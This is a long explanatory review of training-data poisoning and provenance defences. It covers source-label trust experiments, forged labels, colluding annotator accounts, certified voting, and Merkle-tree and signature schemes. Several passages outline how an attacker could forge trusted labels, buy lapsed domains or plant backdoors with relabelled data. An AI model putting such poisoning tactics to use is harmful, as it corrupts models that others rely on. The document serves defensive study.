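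A program can also take a person's place entirely. The political scientist Sean Westwood built one that answers online surveys, and it evaded the standard checks 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. However, Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, concluded in a later study that chatbots are not yet widespread in survey data. Prolific's own checker identified all 125 surveys that AI systems had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 human participants, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

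These two results are compatible. Westwood designed his program to escape detection and tested it against different checks, while four of the five systems in Prolific's test were ordinary commercial products. Prolific also has an interest in the result, and its sample was small. With no false alarms among 124 people, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, at 95% confidence. If 1% of 10,000 submissions came from AI, a checker with that rate would flag about 240 honest people along with the 100 fakes.

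Cruder checks misclassify honest people as bots more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a dispute over a study that treated anyone who failed an attention check as a bot. Sulik, who criticized the study, pointed out that people fail such checks at a similar rate. A failed check may mean the answer is worthless as data, but it isn't evidence that a machine wrote it.

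The figures from Mechanical Turk and Prolific measure different things, so they don't show a decline. Veselovsky and colleagues counted people who did the task with a model's help, whereas Prolific's test concerned surveys that an AI system completed alone. A checker that recognises automated behaviour could well miss a real person who reads the question, asks a chatbot and types in the reply. That may be the worse problem for training data, because annotators who consult the same model will tend to share its mistakes, which a majority vote won't correct.

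## Do models learn to trust labelled sources, and does that reward forgery?

Developers usually discard source labels once the admission pipeline has used them. The model then trains on the influenza article and a forum post about flu in the same way, without their web addresses. If developers left the addresses attached, the model could learn how much to rely on text from each source. It might give less weight to bad sources, but a forged label naming a good source might become more valuable.

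### An experiment with two random tags

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024, first released in 2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model learns, without being trained to, which sources are reliable. They fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open language model, on facts about 4,000 famous people.

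1. They replaced each person's name with a random alias, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra.
2. In the first stage, the model trained on questions and answers about the aliases (xyz was a queen) and, separately, on definitions stating whom an alias stood for. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings. Definitions under the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions under the unreliable tag never did.
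3. In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases. The tags were the only clue to whether it should rely on them.
4. The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases.

The model did better on aliases defined under the reliable tag. The gap was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it widened when the researchers asked for the name behind an alias. During training, the model had learned to predict the definitions equally well under both tags, but it made more use of the reliably tagged ones when answering questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this *implicit meta-learning*, because the first stage of training changed how the model learned in the second.

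The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. This may be partly because small models lack the necessary facts, such as that Socrates did not live in Britain. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 and in an image classifier, but results for T5, another language model, were unclear.

When asked for names, the model did even better on aliases defined under a third tag, which it had never seen before, than on those defined under the reliable tag. It may have mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag, in which case a forger could do as well with an unknown label as with a trusted one. But when the researchers combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

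### When a tag is almost always right

In a further test, each tag was sometimes wrong. A share α of the definitions under the reliable tag were true, and the same share under the unreliable tag were false. At α = 0.5 the tags carried no information, and the model relied more on definitions that agreed with the answers than on those that didn't, whatever their tag. As α rose, the tag mattered more. At 0.95, the model absorbed false definitions under the reliable tag more than true definitions under the unreliable one. These definitions came from the first stage, so the training data also included five answers about each alias, and if the alias had a false definition, all five contradicted it.

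A rational reader can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose the reader starts out undecided about a statement, and the other evidence favours the truth by 10 to 1. The reliable tag multiplies the odds that the statement is true by α/(1 − α), and the unreliable tag divides them by the same factor.

| How often the tags are right (α) | Belief in a false statement, reliable tag | Belief in a true statement, unreliable tag |
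|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 91% |
| 75% | 23% | 77% |
| 90% | 47% | 53% |
| 95% | 66% | 34% |
| 99% | 91% | 9% |

Once α passes 10/11, or about 91%, the tag outweighs the evidence. The reader can't tell that the false statement is an exception, so the earlier true statements under the same tag make it more credible.

With no other evidence, belief in a claim is α if the claim is tagged reliable and 1 − α if it is tagged unreliable. A forger who replaces the unreliable tag with the reliable one therefore raises belief by 2α − 1, and this gain is larger when the tags are more informative. If η = 1 − α is the tag's error rate, the gain equals 1 − 2η, which is also the factor by which random label noise shrinks the differences between rules.

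The real model relied on labelled definitions more than this reader, who would have rejected a definition that five answers contradicted. It was poor at combining evidence from separate documents, and in the basic experiment it never inferred an alias's true name from the answers alone.

In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) found a similar dependence on labels beside a question. They fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which a note, such as "Reward: 5", always marked the correct option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97–100% of the time. Replacing "Reward" with a nonsense word worked just as well. Without any notes, the models still got 72–78% of answers right on average, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

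Here too, models followed the notes more when the notes had been more reliable in training. On a set of science questions, one model followed a misplaced note 95% of the time if the notes had always been right in training, but only 5% of the time if they had been right half the time. On maths problems, this rate rose most steeply when the notes had been right about 86% to 94% of the time. Without notes, models trained with perfect notes scored only 32–41% on the maths problems, compared with 81–87% for models whose notes had been right half the time. A very reliable label may therefore leave a model less able to detect when the label is wrong, although Jia and Wu can't explain the lower scores and did not see them on common-sense questions. Telling two of the models to ignore the notes had almost no effect.

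A note that points to the answer is a much stronger cue than the name of a website above a training document, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how much a forger would gain from a fake address. Some of the dependence on notes may also predate the training, since a model fine-tuned on general instructions without notes still followed a misleading note in 60% of its answers.

### Web addresses in pretraining

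Several teams have labelled ordinary pretraining text, mainly to make training more efficient. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's domain name in front of it for the first 90% of training, then left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. With this method, called MeCo, a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

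Placing a web address before a question also affected the finished model's accuracy. It got 60.9% of common-sense questions right after the address of a trivia website and 53.6% after that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses that sounded suitable for the task improved its scores too. If names have a similar effect during training, a forger might get some of the benefit of a trusted domain by registering a new one with a reassuring name. However, Gao and colleagues also tested addresses turned into meaningless codes, and concluded that addresses help in training mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

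In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained a model of similar size with full web addresses. After 60 billion tokens it matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, but only when each test question came with five worked examples. Without the examples, it scored 46.9% after the full 100 billion tokens, against 46.7% for the ordinary model. Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce MeCo's benefit, possibly because they used different data, models and test software.

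In that study, rough labels for quality and topic didn't speed up training. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) found that more detailed labels did. The scores are averages over nine tests after training on 100 billion tokens.

| Label placed before the text | Average score | Tokens needed to match 100 billion without labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 100 billion |
| Full web address | 47.7% | 60 billion |
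| Quality score, three levels | 46.6% | no saving |
| Quality score, at least ten times finer | 47.3% | 60 billion |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7% | no saving |
| Topic and format, described freely | 47.3% | 80 billion |

Combining the address with the detailed quality score brought no further gain.

These savings show that labels help models learn, but not that models trust text from reliable sources more. An address may help because it reveals the subject and style of the page. The kind of label also affects how someone could forge it. A program assigns the quality score after reading the text, so a forger can try to raise it by writing differently. To use a trusted address, the forger has to get text onto the trusted site, for example by buying its lapsed domain.

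### Can models discount a poor source?

Models often fail to discount poor sources, so attaching labels to training data could still help. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models documents labelled with their sources and told them to ignore untrustworthy ones. In one task, the only document that answered the question was untrustworthy, so the correct response was some form of "I don't know." GPT-4o and o3 repeated the document's answer more than 99% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, repeated it for 37% of 4chan posts and 71% of fan fiction.

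Models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. For 11 of 12 pairs of sources, o3 gave the reliable answer at least 92% of the time. All the models could identify the better sources when asked, so the problem was in applying that judgement. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that pretraining with source labels might help.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5, in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. They asked each model for a number, told it that a named news site gave a different one, and asked again. When two sites were compared, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable site only 51–52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were tiny. Larger and newer models were no better at this. When the models had to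 rate the site first, their ratings agreed moderately with published ratings, and they took more account of the source.

Other studies have found that a source's name has much stronger effects. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 models in *Whose Facts Win?* and found that they preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating a claim from the less credible sources could reverse the preference. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) reports that labelling an item with a preferred source made models choose it more often when shopping or booking hotels for a user. About two-thirds of the time, models chose an item from a preferred source over one from a disfavoured source that met one more of the user's requirements.

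Models can also use a source's track record if the prompt contains one. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) showed six models the records of two fictional river forecasters, one right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. The models rated a new forecast 15 to 41 points more likely, on a 100-point scale, if it came from the better forecaster. Five of them carried this trust over to claims about the causes of events such as a fever, but hardly at all to claims about spirits. But in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards a hint even when told that its source was right 0% of the time.

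These findings are compatible if models respond more to obvious signs of authority than to reliability. The words "government agency" are such a sign, whereas the names of two news sites may not show which is more accurate. This tendency would help a forger, who can copy a sign of authority without a record of accuracy. But all these tests concern labels that a trained model reads in a prompt, and labels in training data might affect a model differently.

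### What a forger might gain

*Believe It or Not* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on synthetic documents that supported a false fact. It made no difference whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none at all. Stating the false fact directly and consistently mattered much more. However, each set of documents used only one of these approaches to citation, and every document supported the false fact. The models therefore had no chance to learn that some sources were more reliable than others, as models could from the random tags.

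No one seems to have published an experiment that puts forged source labels into pretraining data and measures how much more the model believes the text. A direct test would place the same false statements under a trusted web address, under an untrusted one and under none, then question the model without showing any address. The model might learn only what kind of text each site tends to contain, in which case a false statement would have little influence unless the site's address appeared in the prompt.

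For now, it is reasonable to think that attached labels could help against ordinary bad sources but make a good forgery more rewarding. Suppose the rational reader has tags that are right 95% of the time and no other evidence. 10,000 false documents honestly carry the unreliable tag, and a forger puts 250 more under the reliable one. Without tags, the reader would give each statement a 50% chance of being true. With tags, average belief in all 10,250 false documents falls to about 7%, but belief in the 250 forged ones rises to 95%. If the reliable tag also covers a million honest documents, the forgeries barely affect the tag's accuracy, so the reader has no reason to trust it less.

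This extra reward probably matters most for false claims that honest text contradicts. A backdoor may work with much less trust, since honest text doesn't contradict it.

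## What can be guaranteed by comparing many sources?

Source labels can be useful even if the model never sees them, because they let a developer compare sources. If 20 hospitals send labelled X-rays and 17 of the collections support the same rule, the other three are suspect. Such comparisons can give stronger guarantees than any method that treats the data as one pool, as long as attackers can't submit their own data under the honest hospitals' names.

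### When most sources are honest

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, study N sources that each supply m labelled examples. An attacker controls fewer than half of the sources and can replace everything in them, knowing all the data and the learning method. The other k sources are honest and draw their examples from the same mixture. The learner keeps each source's data separate at first:

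1. For every pair of sources, it finds the rule whose error rate differs most between the two datasets. This largest difference is the distance between the sources.
2. It trusts a source that is within a set distance of at least half of the others.
3. It pools the data from the trusted sources and trains on them in the ordinary way.

Honest sources pass because, with enough data, they are all close to one another. Since corrupted sources are a minority, one can pass only if it is close to at least one honest source. Any rule then has a similar error rate on both sources, so admitting the corrupted one does little harm.

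Let c be the share of sources that are corrupted. Leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and the complexity of the rules, the learned rule's error exceeds that of the best available rule by at most about

1/√(km) + c/√m.

The first term is the ordinary sampling error from km honest examples, which would remain even without the corrupted sources. The second is the error that attackers can add without standing out. Two honest sources with m examples each differ by roughly 1/√m by chance, so the learner has to tolerate differences of that size. The corrupted sources can all deviate by that amount in the same direction, and because they make up a share c of the data, they shift the result by about c/√m. The second term disappears if nobody attacks. The learner doesn't need c as an input.

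More data per source shrinks both terms, but more sources shrink only the first. In this table, a fifth of the sources are corrupted. The numbers omit the constants, so they are useful only for comparing rows.

| Sources | Examples per source | First term | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10,000 | 0.25% | 0.20% | 0.45% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 0.025% | 0.20% | 0.225% |
| 20 | 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 0.02% | 0.045% |

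Other methods share this weakness, because Konstantinov and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee an extra error below c/(8m), however many sources there are. For example, suppose a rare document makes up one in 50,000 of the honest data. With 20 sources of 10,000 examples each, four of them corrupted, the 16 honest sources contain about three copies in total, and each corrupted source can contain one copy with the wrong label. With 2,000 sources there are about 320 correct copies and 400 false ones, so the correct label is still unclear. But with 20 sources of a million examples each, every honest source contains about 20 copies, so 16 sources give the correct label and four give the wrong one.

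Merging the sources first would lose this advantage. The four corrupted sources could supply enough false copies to outnumber the 320 correct ones, and the learner could no longer tell that the false copies all came from four sources. For any learner that merges its sources, some attack on a fifth of them produces an error above 3.1% with a probability of more than one in twenty. Neither more data nor a robust training method applied to the merged data removes this limit.

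### What the theorem assumes about source labels

The theorem needs more than half of the sources to be intact. An attacker who can write under every source label can leave none intact by changing only a little of each. Suppose 1% of the examples in each of 100 sources are forged in the same way. The sources stay close to one another, so they all pass the comparison, and the developer ends up with one dataset that is 1% corrupted. The Kearns and Li limit for a single dataset then applies, so no learner can guarantee an error below about 1%. The figure is 2% if the attacker sees all the data before choosing what to change. By contrast, an attacker who fully controls 40 of the 100 sources but can't change the rest does less and less harm as the sources get larger.

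An attacker can sometimes write in many sources without forgery, since anyone can post in open comment sections. If domains are cheap and each counts as a source, the attacker can also register enough new ones to control a majority of the sources.

The assumption that honest sources draw from the same mixture is also doubtful for web text. A medical archive and a joke forum would differ greatly even if both were honest. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a result by Qiao for sources that contain different kinds of items but label them by the same rule. In that setting, a learner can robustly find a good rule for each source, but not one rule for all of them. The theorem also doesn't account for computing time, and step 1 requires a search through every possible rule, which is unrealistic for a neural network. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) uses a more practical method, which combines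 the training gradients from separate sources, and suggests that this method too gives more protection when each honest source supplies more data.

### Dropping groups that lower accuracy

*Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a practical filter. The filter groups the training data by some part of the provenance record, such as the device that produced each reading. For each group, the developer trains one model with the group and one without it, and tests both on a trusted set. If the model without the group is more accurate, the developer drops the group.

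They tested the filter on simulated devices, each sending either only honest or only poisoned readings. They compared it with calibrated RONI, an older method that tests readings individually. The table shows accuracy on a two-class task when each device sent 70 readings.

| Devices compromised | No filter | Calibrated RONI | Provenance filter | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.8% | 90.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% |
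| 20% | 67.6% | 72.8% | 79.2% | 93.0% |
| 40% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 76.0% | 92.9% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 59.8% | 92.6% |

Testing whole groups makes the effect of the poison easier to detect and takes far fewer training runs. But a mistake does more harm, because it discards everything an honest device sent. With 50 readings per device and 10% of devices compromised, filtering lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 83.4%. The trusted set also has to be large enough. In a test with ten honest devices and two compromised ones, the filter began to help at about 120 trusted readings, and detection was nearly perfect at 280.

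Without a trusted set, the developer can hold back half of each device's data for testing. When judging a device, the developer must exclude that device's own test data. In one example, dropping a compromised device raised accuracy from 82% to 93% on the other devices' data, but appeared to lower it from 82% to 78% when the compromised device's false readings stayed in the test.

Two devices can get around this precaution together. *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, a follow-up by the same group, simulated one device that distorted the model and a second whose readings only the distorted model classified in line with their labels. Removing the first device then seemed to lower accuracy from 89% to 78%, so that device looked honest. Rechecking every device after each removal would help, but the number of training runs would grow with the square of the number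 of devices. Without a trusted set, the filter stopped helping once a quarter of the data was poisoned.

The filter also requires tamper-proof provenance, for which Baracaldo and colleagues suggest sensors that sign their readings. An attacker who could rewrite the records could spread false readings across all the devices so that no group stood out, or attribute them to an honest device to get that device dropped. The filter is better suited to a compromised source, as when a factory releases chemicals beside a regulator's sensor. The record then correctly names the sensor, and the false readings stay in one group.

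### Targeted forgeries that average accuracy misses

The original filter is meant for attackers who want to lower overall accuracy, so it would probably miss a targeted forgery. Dahme's 48 relabelled trucks left overall accuracy unchanged, so dropping the group that contained them would not have visibly improved it. Even a loss of 2.7 points, the most that trucks could account for, could be hard to detect with a trusted set of 280 recordings, which would contain only about eight trucks. Accuracy measured on 280 recordings has a standard error of about two points, although comparing two models on the same recordings reduces the noise.

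The follow-up recommends choosing a measure that suits the attacker's likely goal. For the truck forgery, that measure would be accuracy for each class, if the trusted set contained enough trucks. A backdoor would escape that check too.

### Inferring reliability from agreement

When several annotators label the same items, a developer can estimate how reliable each one is without knowing any of the correct labels. The standard method is due to Dawid and Skene, who published it in 1979. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the calculation, which alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the annotators:

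1. Start with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote.
2. For each annotator, estimate how often they give each label to items of each true class. This table is the annotator's *confusion matrix*.
3. Use these tables to recalculate the probability of each possible true label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

In step 3, the probability that an item belongs to class y is proportional to

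π_y × θ₁(v₁ | y) × θ₂(v₂ | y) × …,

where π_y is the share of items in class y, and θ_j(v_j | y) is the probability that annotator j gives the label v_j to an item of that class. Suppose hazardous and harmless documents are equally common. An annotator who is right 90% of the time marks a document as hazardous, and two who are right 60% of the time mark it as harmless. The products are 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 for hazardous and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 for harmless. The document is therefore probably hazardous, by odds of 4 to 1, although the majority voted the other way.

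*Online Crowdsourcing* (2015) points out that the method can settle on estimates that aren't the best fit to the votes. *Snorkel* (2017) gives an error guarantee for two classes that requires the annotators' average accuracy to be above one half. A condition like this is necessary because votes from people who are mostly wrong look the same as votes from people who are mostly right about the opposite labels.

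Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, which AI annotators often don't. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was worth only about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a case in which two of three annotators tend to make the same mistakes, and assuming independence leads to the wrong label even when the calculation uses each annotator's true error rates. *JABER* (2026) describes a method that treats agreement as possible evidence of either a correct label or a shared bias, and reassesses both as new judgements come in.

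### Collusion and false identities

People can also coordinate their answers, and one person can pose as many. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes workers who run several accounts and submit the same random answers from all of them. Honest workers who disagree with these answers may then look unreliable and have their work rejected.

A patient attacker could do more with fewer accounts. Suppose ten honest annotators are each right 80% of the time, and eight of them label a document correctly while two get it wrong. Together, their votes favour the correct label by 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. An attacker then adds two accounts that label 99% of documents correctly and lie about the rest. The method treats each as an independent annotator with 99% accuracy, so if both lie about this document, their votes favour the false label by 99², or 9,801 to 1, which outweighs the ten honest votes.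 Dawid and Skene's model assumes that each annotator has the same error rates on all items of a class, so it can't represent someone who is honest except about a few chosen items.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) proposes sorting annotators into an honest group and an adversarial one. The method then merges the adversarial group's answers and counts them as those of one additional annotator. That would reduce the influence of 50 false accounts to that of one, but only if the method recognised them. Accounts that are right 99% of the time would probably end up in the honest group.

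### What a small trusted set adds

A few verified labels can settle disputes that comparing sources alone can't. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies workers who rate the quality of items. An unknown share h of the workers are reliable, and the rest may behave in any way, including colluding. A manager who rates a few items personally can then select almost all of the good items while admitting at most a share ε of bad ones. Neither the manager's work nor each worker's grows with the size of the dataset.

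The number of ratings needed can still be very large. If b is the share of items that are good and h is the share of workers who are reliable, the manager needs a number of ratings proportional to 1/(bε²), and each worker needs one proportional to 1/(bh³ε⁴), apart from logarithmic factors. If half of the items are good, half of the workers are reliable and ε is 10%, these expressions come to 200 and 160,000. The result proves that a small trusted set is enough in principle, but the method is hardly practical. False accounts lower h, and halving h means each worker must rate eight times as much.

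*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies learning when only a fraction of the data is genuine, even if that fraction is far below one half. An attacker who controls half of the data can make a copy of the genuine half that points to a different answer, and no method can tell which half is real. But the learner can still produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to correct. This is possible because false data either resemble the genuine data and do limited harm, or differ enough to form a separate cluster. The learner can then choose among the M answers on the list using a number of verified items roughly proportional to the logarithm of M.

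The chosen answer may still be inaccurate. If a fraction h of the data is genuine and has a spread of σ, the error in estimating an average can be about σ/√h, which is more than twice the spread when a fifth of the data is genuine. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods could produce only low-accuracy lists, and that the error carries over to the final choice.

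A small trusted set also provides little evidence about rare items. If two candidate rules disagree on only one document in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 randomly chosen verified documents to have a 95% chance of including one that distinguishes them. The developer would need far fewer if they were chosen from the rare group, but would have to know which group to check.

### Votes that a few false labels cannot overturn

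Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the damage from false labels without trying to find them. They split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each part and combine the models' votes on each new input. For each input, they compute a *certificate*, a number of changes to the training data that provably can't alter the answer.

Suppose 250 models vote on a picture. "Truck" gets 150 votes, "deer" gets 60, and the other 40 are scattered among other classes. Changing one label affects only one model, so at worst it moves one vote from "truck" to "deer" and narrows the lead of 90 by two. After 45 such changes, the two classes are tied at 105. The prediction is therefore guaranteed to stay "truck" after up to 45 label changes if "truck" wins ties, or up to 44 if "deer" does, whichever labels the attacker chooses.

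This calculation requires every item to stay in the same part when its label changes. Levine and Feizi ensure this by assigning items to parts without using their labels. Their general version also covers added and removed items. It assigns each item by its content and label together, so changing a label can move the item and affect two parts. The same votes would then guarantee the answer against only 22 changed labels.

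The table shows results on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. "Withstood" is the number of changes at which half of the test images still have a correct, certified answer.

| Parts | Accuracy, label changes only | Label changes withstood | Accuracy, general version | Added or removed images withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90.9% | 25 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 90.3% | 124 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 | 44.5% | none |

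Splitting the data into more parts gives an attacker more votes to overturn, but leaves each model less to learn from. The label-only version avoids most of this loss because its models share features learned from all the images without using their labels. It assumes that nobody has tampered with the images. For ordinary test images, it withstands a median of 392 label changes, more than the 300 Jha and colleagues used to plant a backdoor. This median doesn't show how many images with a trigger would be safe.

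According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), voting of this kind is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the paper's conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible from little data. That factor may be large enough to matter. The usual certificate assumes that a single false label can always change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many false labels each model can withstand. In one setting on CIFAR-10, splitting the data into ten parts gave a median certificate of 219 label changes, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. In several tests, a single model trained on all the data had stronger guarantees than the vote, so splitting the data may not always be worthwhile. The calculation is exact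 only for infinitely wide networks, which are easier to analyse.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended voting to language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They fine-tuned 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model, each on 100 examples, to choose the right software tool for a request. For the median request, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the vote choose a particular wrong tool. The vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. However, an answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3. All the copies started from the same pretrained model, so the guarantee doesn't cover poison in the pretraining data.

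### Voting by source or by date

If each part is a source, the vote also protects against attackers who control whole sources. With 150 votes against 60, an attacker could take over 44 sources and fill them with any number of false items without changing the answer. However, models trained on single sources are likely to be less accurate, especially if the sources are small or cover different subjects. A developer with thousands of sources could reduce this problem by putting several whole sources in each part.

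This protection depends on the source labels. An attacker who controls one source but can forge other sources' labels could reach 46 parts with 46 items. An attacker who bought 46 lapsed domains might do the same without forgery, if each domain counted as a separate source.

In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) group data by date instead, because one attacker can pose as many users and post any number of items. They train one model on each month's data and let the latest models vote. If 24 monthly models vote and an attack began at most eight months ago, it can have affected only the eight newest. If the other 16 split 13 to 3, the attack can't change the result, because the losing side can get at most 11 votes.

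Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, which the models sorted into 41 categories. With 24 monthly models, they could guarantee the answers for a sizeable share of headlines against attacks that began as much as 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted as long as 6 to 9 months. These guarantees held for any number of false headlines. Even without an attack, a model trained on the latest month was only about 54% accurate.

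The guarantee assumes that attackers can't backdate items, though they may choose when to post and may even block an honest item and repost it later. A publication date on a web page doesn't meet this condition, because whoever runs the site can write any date there. The date when the developer's own crawler first stored the text is safer, but it has to be tied to the content rather than the address, which may have changed hands. An attacker who started more than two years ago could have reached all 24 models.

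## What does a cryptographic signature prove about data?

The guarantees from comparing sources fail if attackers can submit data under other sources' names. Digital signatures can prevent such forgery. If a hospital signs its X-rays with a secret key, nobody without the key can pass off other images as the hospital's. But the signature doesn't prove that the data is correct, because any labels that were already false when the hospital signed them are still false.

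### Four signed records

Dahme proposes protecting the vehicle recordings with a *Merkle tree*, which reduces any number of records to a single fingerprint. With four recordings, it works like this:

1. The developer hashes each recording's identifier, class label and file contents together. The results are the leaves of the tree.
2. The developer hashes leaves 1 and 2 together, and leaves 3 and 4 together.
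3. Hashing those two results together gives the *root*.
4. The developer signs the root with a secret key.

Leaf i is H(idᵢ ‖ yᵢ ‖ hᵢ), where H is the hash function, yᵢ is the label, hᵢ is the hash of the file, and ‖ means joining end to end.

Suppose someone changes the label of recording 2 from "truck" to "car" after the developer has signed. The fingerprints below are invented and shortened to two characters; real ones usually have 64.

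| | When signed | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf 1, "car" | 3f | 3f |
| Leaf 2, "truck" changed to "car" | a8 | 51 |
| Leaf 3, "tram" | 0c | 0c |
| Leaf 4, "truck" | e7 | e7 |
| Leaves 1 and 2 together | 94 | 2d |
| Leaves 3 and 4 together | 6b | 6b |
| Root | d0 | 78 |

The signature is for root d0, but the training program computes root 78, so it refuses to load the data. To pass this check, the forger would need either the secret key or a different set of records with root d0. Nobody knows how to find such a set for a good hash function.

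Now suppose an annotator falsely labels recording 2 as "car" before the developer builds the tree. The developer then computes a root of 78 and signs it, and every later check succeeds as long as the false label remains. If someone without the key corrects the label, the check fails even though the label is now right.

With a tree, unlike a single hash of the whole dataset, anyone can check one record without downloading the others. Checking recording 2 takes only leaf 1 and the combined hash of leaves 3 and 4. The number of extra hashes grows with the logarithm of the number of records, so it is at most 14 for the 9,600 Melbourne recordings and 30 for a billion documents.

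### The exact guarantee

A valid signature proves that a person or program with access to a particular secret key signed these exact bytes, and that the bytes have not changed since. This assumes that the algorithms are sound and that the verifier knows whose key it is. Dahme recommends signatures that are expected to withstand quantum computers, because a large quantum computer could forge the signatures commonly used today, and a training record may have to stay reliable for a decade or more.

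The signature doesn't prove that the records are true or complete. A provider could delete every recording of a truck at night before building the tree, and the root wouldn't reveal the gap. A dishonest provider could also sign two versions of a dataset and show them to different people. This is easier to discover if the provider publishes the root in an *append-only log*, where anyone can add entries but nobody can remove them. If a provider corrects some labels and signs the new dataset, the signature on the old one remains valid, so an attacker can keep supplying the old dataset to anyone who doesn't check for a newer version.

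What a signature proves also depends on the owner keeping the signing key safe, because anyone who steals the key can make signatures that are indistinguishable from the owner's. The owner can *revoke* the certificate, the document that links the key to its owner, but this protects only people who check for revocation.

Dahme's list of possible attackers includes a compromised annotation company, and signing does little against such a company. If it forges 48 truck labels and then signs its label file, the forged labels carry a genuine signature. Signing does protect against someone who alters the labels later, in storage or on the way to the training program.

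### Signing data on its way into a model

In May 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI data security. They advised developers to track where data came from, check hashes when storing or moving it, and use digital signatures to authenticate revisions. Several research systems show what these practices would involve during training.

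The root of a Merkle tree depends on the order of the records, which is awkward because training programs shuffle their data. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a system that uses a *lattice hash* instead. It turns each item into a row of numbers and adds the rows together, so the total is the same in any order. Each item carries a source identifier, and Sentry keeps a running total for each source. After one full pass through the data, it compares each total with the one that the source's provider signed.

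If someone moves an item from one source to another, both totals change, so Sentry detects a source label forged after signing. Class labels are less safe because, in Gan and Ghodsi's description, an item's hash covers only its raw data, such as the pixels of an image. If so, changing a class label would not change the totals, and Dahme's 48 false labels would pass the check. Including the label in the hash would solve this. The check comes at the end of the first pass, when the model has already trained on any altered item, so the developer would have to discard that training.

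*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system for recording the whole process. It hashes every dataset and model that enters or leaves a processing step. Each step runs in a *trusted execution environment*, an area of a computer that the processor isolates even from the machine's operator, and the environment signs a record of what went in, what ran and what came out. Each record includes the hash of the one before it, forming a chain from the data to the finished model. A cloud company that secretly swapped the dataset or skipped a step would break the chain. But if a web page was already hostile when the crawler stored it, Atlas would record its hash like any other.

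*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes signing a set of claims about each training run, including the versions of the data and code, the settings and the resulting model's hash. Before a dataset or model enters a trusted environment, an automatic gate checks the claims about it, then allows, quarantines or blocks it. The paper acknowledges that a subtle backdoor could still get through.

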